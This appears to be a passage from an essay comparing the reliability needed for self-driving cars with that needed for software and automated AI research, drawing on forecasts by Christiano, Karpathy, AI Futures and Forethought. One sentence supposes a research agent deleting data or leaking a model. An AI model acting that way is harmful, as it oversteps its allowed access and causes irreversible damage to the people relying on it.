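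Christiano rejected the idea that reliability will hold back AI in most jobs as it has held back driving. Driving is unusual even for people, because most of it is easy and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in rare, dangerous moments. A software engineer can write tests and think again before releasing anything. In the same discussion, he gave a new median forecast that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten of the 50 largest US cities in two and a half years, around the start of 2026. By November 2026 Waymo had 13 service areas, so this forecast looks much better than his first.

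Karpathy, by contrast, expects production software to need the same march of nines as driving. Both are right, but about different kinds of software. If an engineer can check a change before release and undo it afterwards, many mistakes do little harm. But if a mistake lets someone copy a database of medical records, rolling back the change won't undo the leak. Self-driving is therefore a good guide to software whose failures can't be undone, but not to most coding.

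### What the forecasting models leave out

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress mostly concern AI research, which doesn't require testing on roads or patients. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that researchers at AI companies can do their jobs entirely on computers, so automating their work avoids the physical bottlenecks that slow robotics and biology, although compute still limits it.

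*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes that limit. In the model, automating more coding helps less as an AI company runs short of compute for experiments. The model doesn't include the automation of hardware research or the wider economy. The 2026 update added the time needed to retrain models after each improvement. One author also allowed for unforeseen delays by setting, in a quarter of the simulations, a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

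These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. The 2025 version also measured progress partly by the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. An agent could meet that standard and still be several nines short of the reliability a hospital or airline would need. The forecasts may be right about AI research, but they don't predict when AI will be reliable enough for safety-critical work.

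Forethought's Tom Davidson examines how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula, which in the notation of Amdahl's law is

S = ((1 − f)K^ρ + fL^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is the amount of thinking, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Amdahl's law is the special case where K is 1, L is s and ρ is −1. With f at 50% and compute fixed, unlimited thinking can raise the pace of progress by at most this much:

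| ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | About 6 |
| −0.2 | About 30 |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, but calls his conclusions tentative. The first row corresponds to Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how easily more code replaces human effort in releasing software. That estimate implies a much tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

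Davidson's reasons for optimism show why AI research may differ from safety-critical work. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and switch to methods that need less compute. They can also try many routes to a better AI and need only one to work. A self-driving car company has some similar options, such as importance sampling, but it can't choose to fix only the easiest failures. Cars that handle everything on a freeway except closed lanes still can't drive there safely.

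Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers physical bottlenecks, including human drug trials, laboratory equipment and experiments that must run in sequence. It still concludes that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress at all. This forecast is compatible with a structural lag, since a world with a century's worth of new mathematics and a decade's worth of drug trials would have a very large one.

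### Whether AI research needs many nines

Research can succeed despite many failures, because one good result can make up for many bad attempts. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a team of AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed, and an experimental conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, 16 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one paper. Agents often fail repeatedly at the same task, so reaching 99% would probably take more attempts, but each extra attempt takes only computing time.

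The check on the results has to be much more reliable than the attempts. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and a test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. About 60 ideas pass, and only one in six of them works. For 95% of the accepted ideas to be good, the test could pass only about one bad idea in 2,000. Requiring ideas to pass three independent tests, each with the original 5% error rate, would be more than enough, and this is practical if each test takes minutes. This is also why it matters that some models rarely repeat their experiments.

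Agents already do well when they can use a score to check whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Agents do worse when they have to judge their own work. R&D World describes research agents that struggled to tell which ideas deserved a week of computing and when to give up on one. When these agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but they largely failed to fix them.

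Some research mistakes are expensive, such as an error that ruins a months-long training run. AI companies reduce this risk by testing changes at small scale first. But the researchers Forethought interviewed pointed out that some methods work only at large scale, so a good idea can fail a small test. An agent could also delete data or leak a model, and trying again wouldn't undo the damage. Automated research therefore needs many nines of reliability in its security and its most expensive steps, but not in most of its experiments.

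The same tolerance for failure applies to research on reliability. An AI system looking for a better way to recognise closed lanes can fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth, if engineers have a test to identify the successful version. They can test it quickly on recorded and simulated closures, but showing that it works on closures nobody has recorded still requires miles of driving on real roads.
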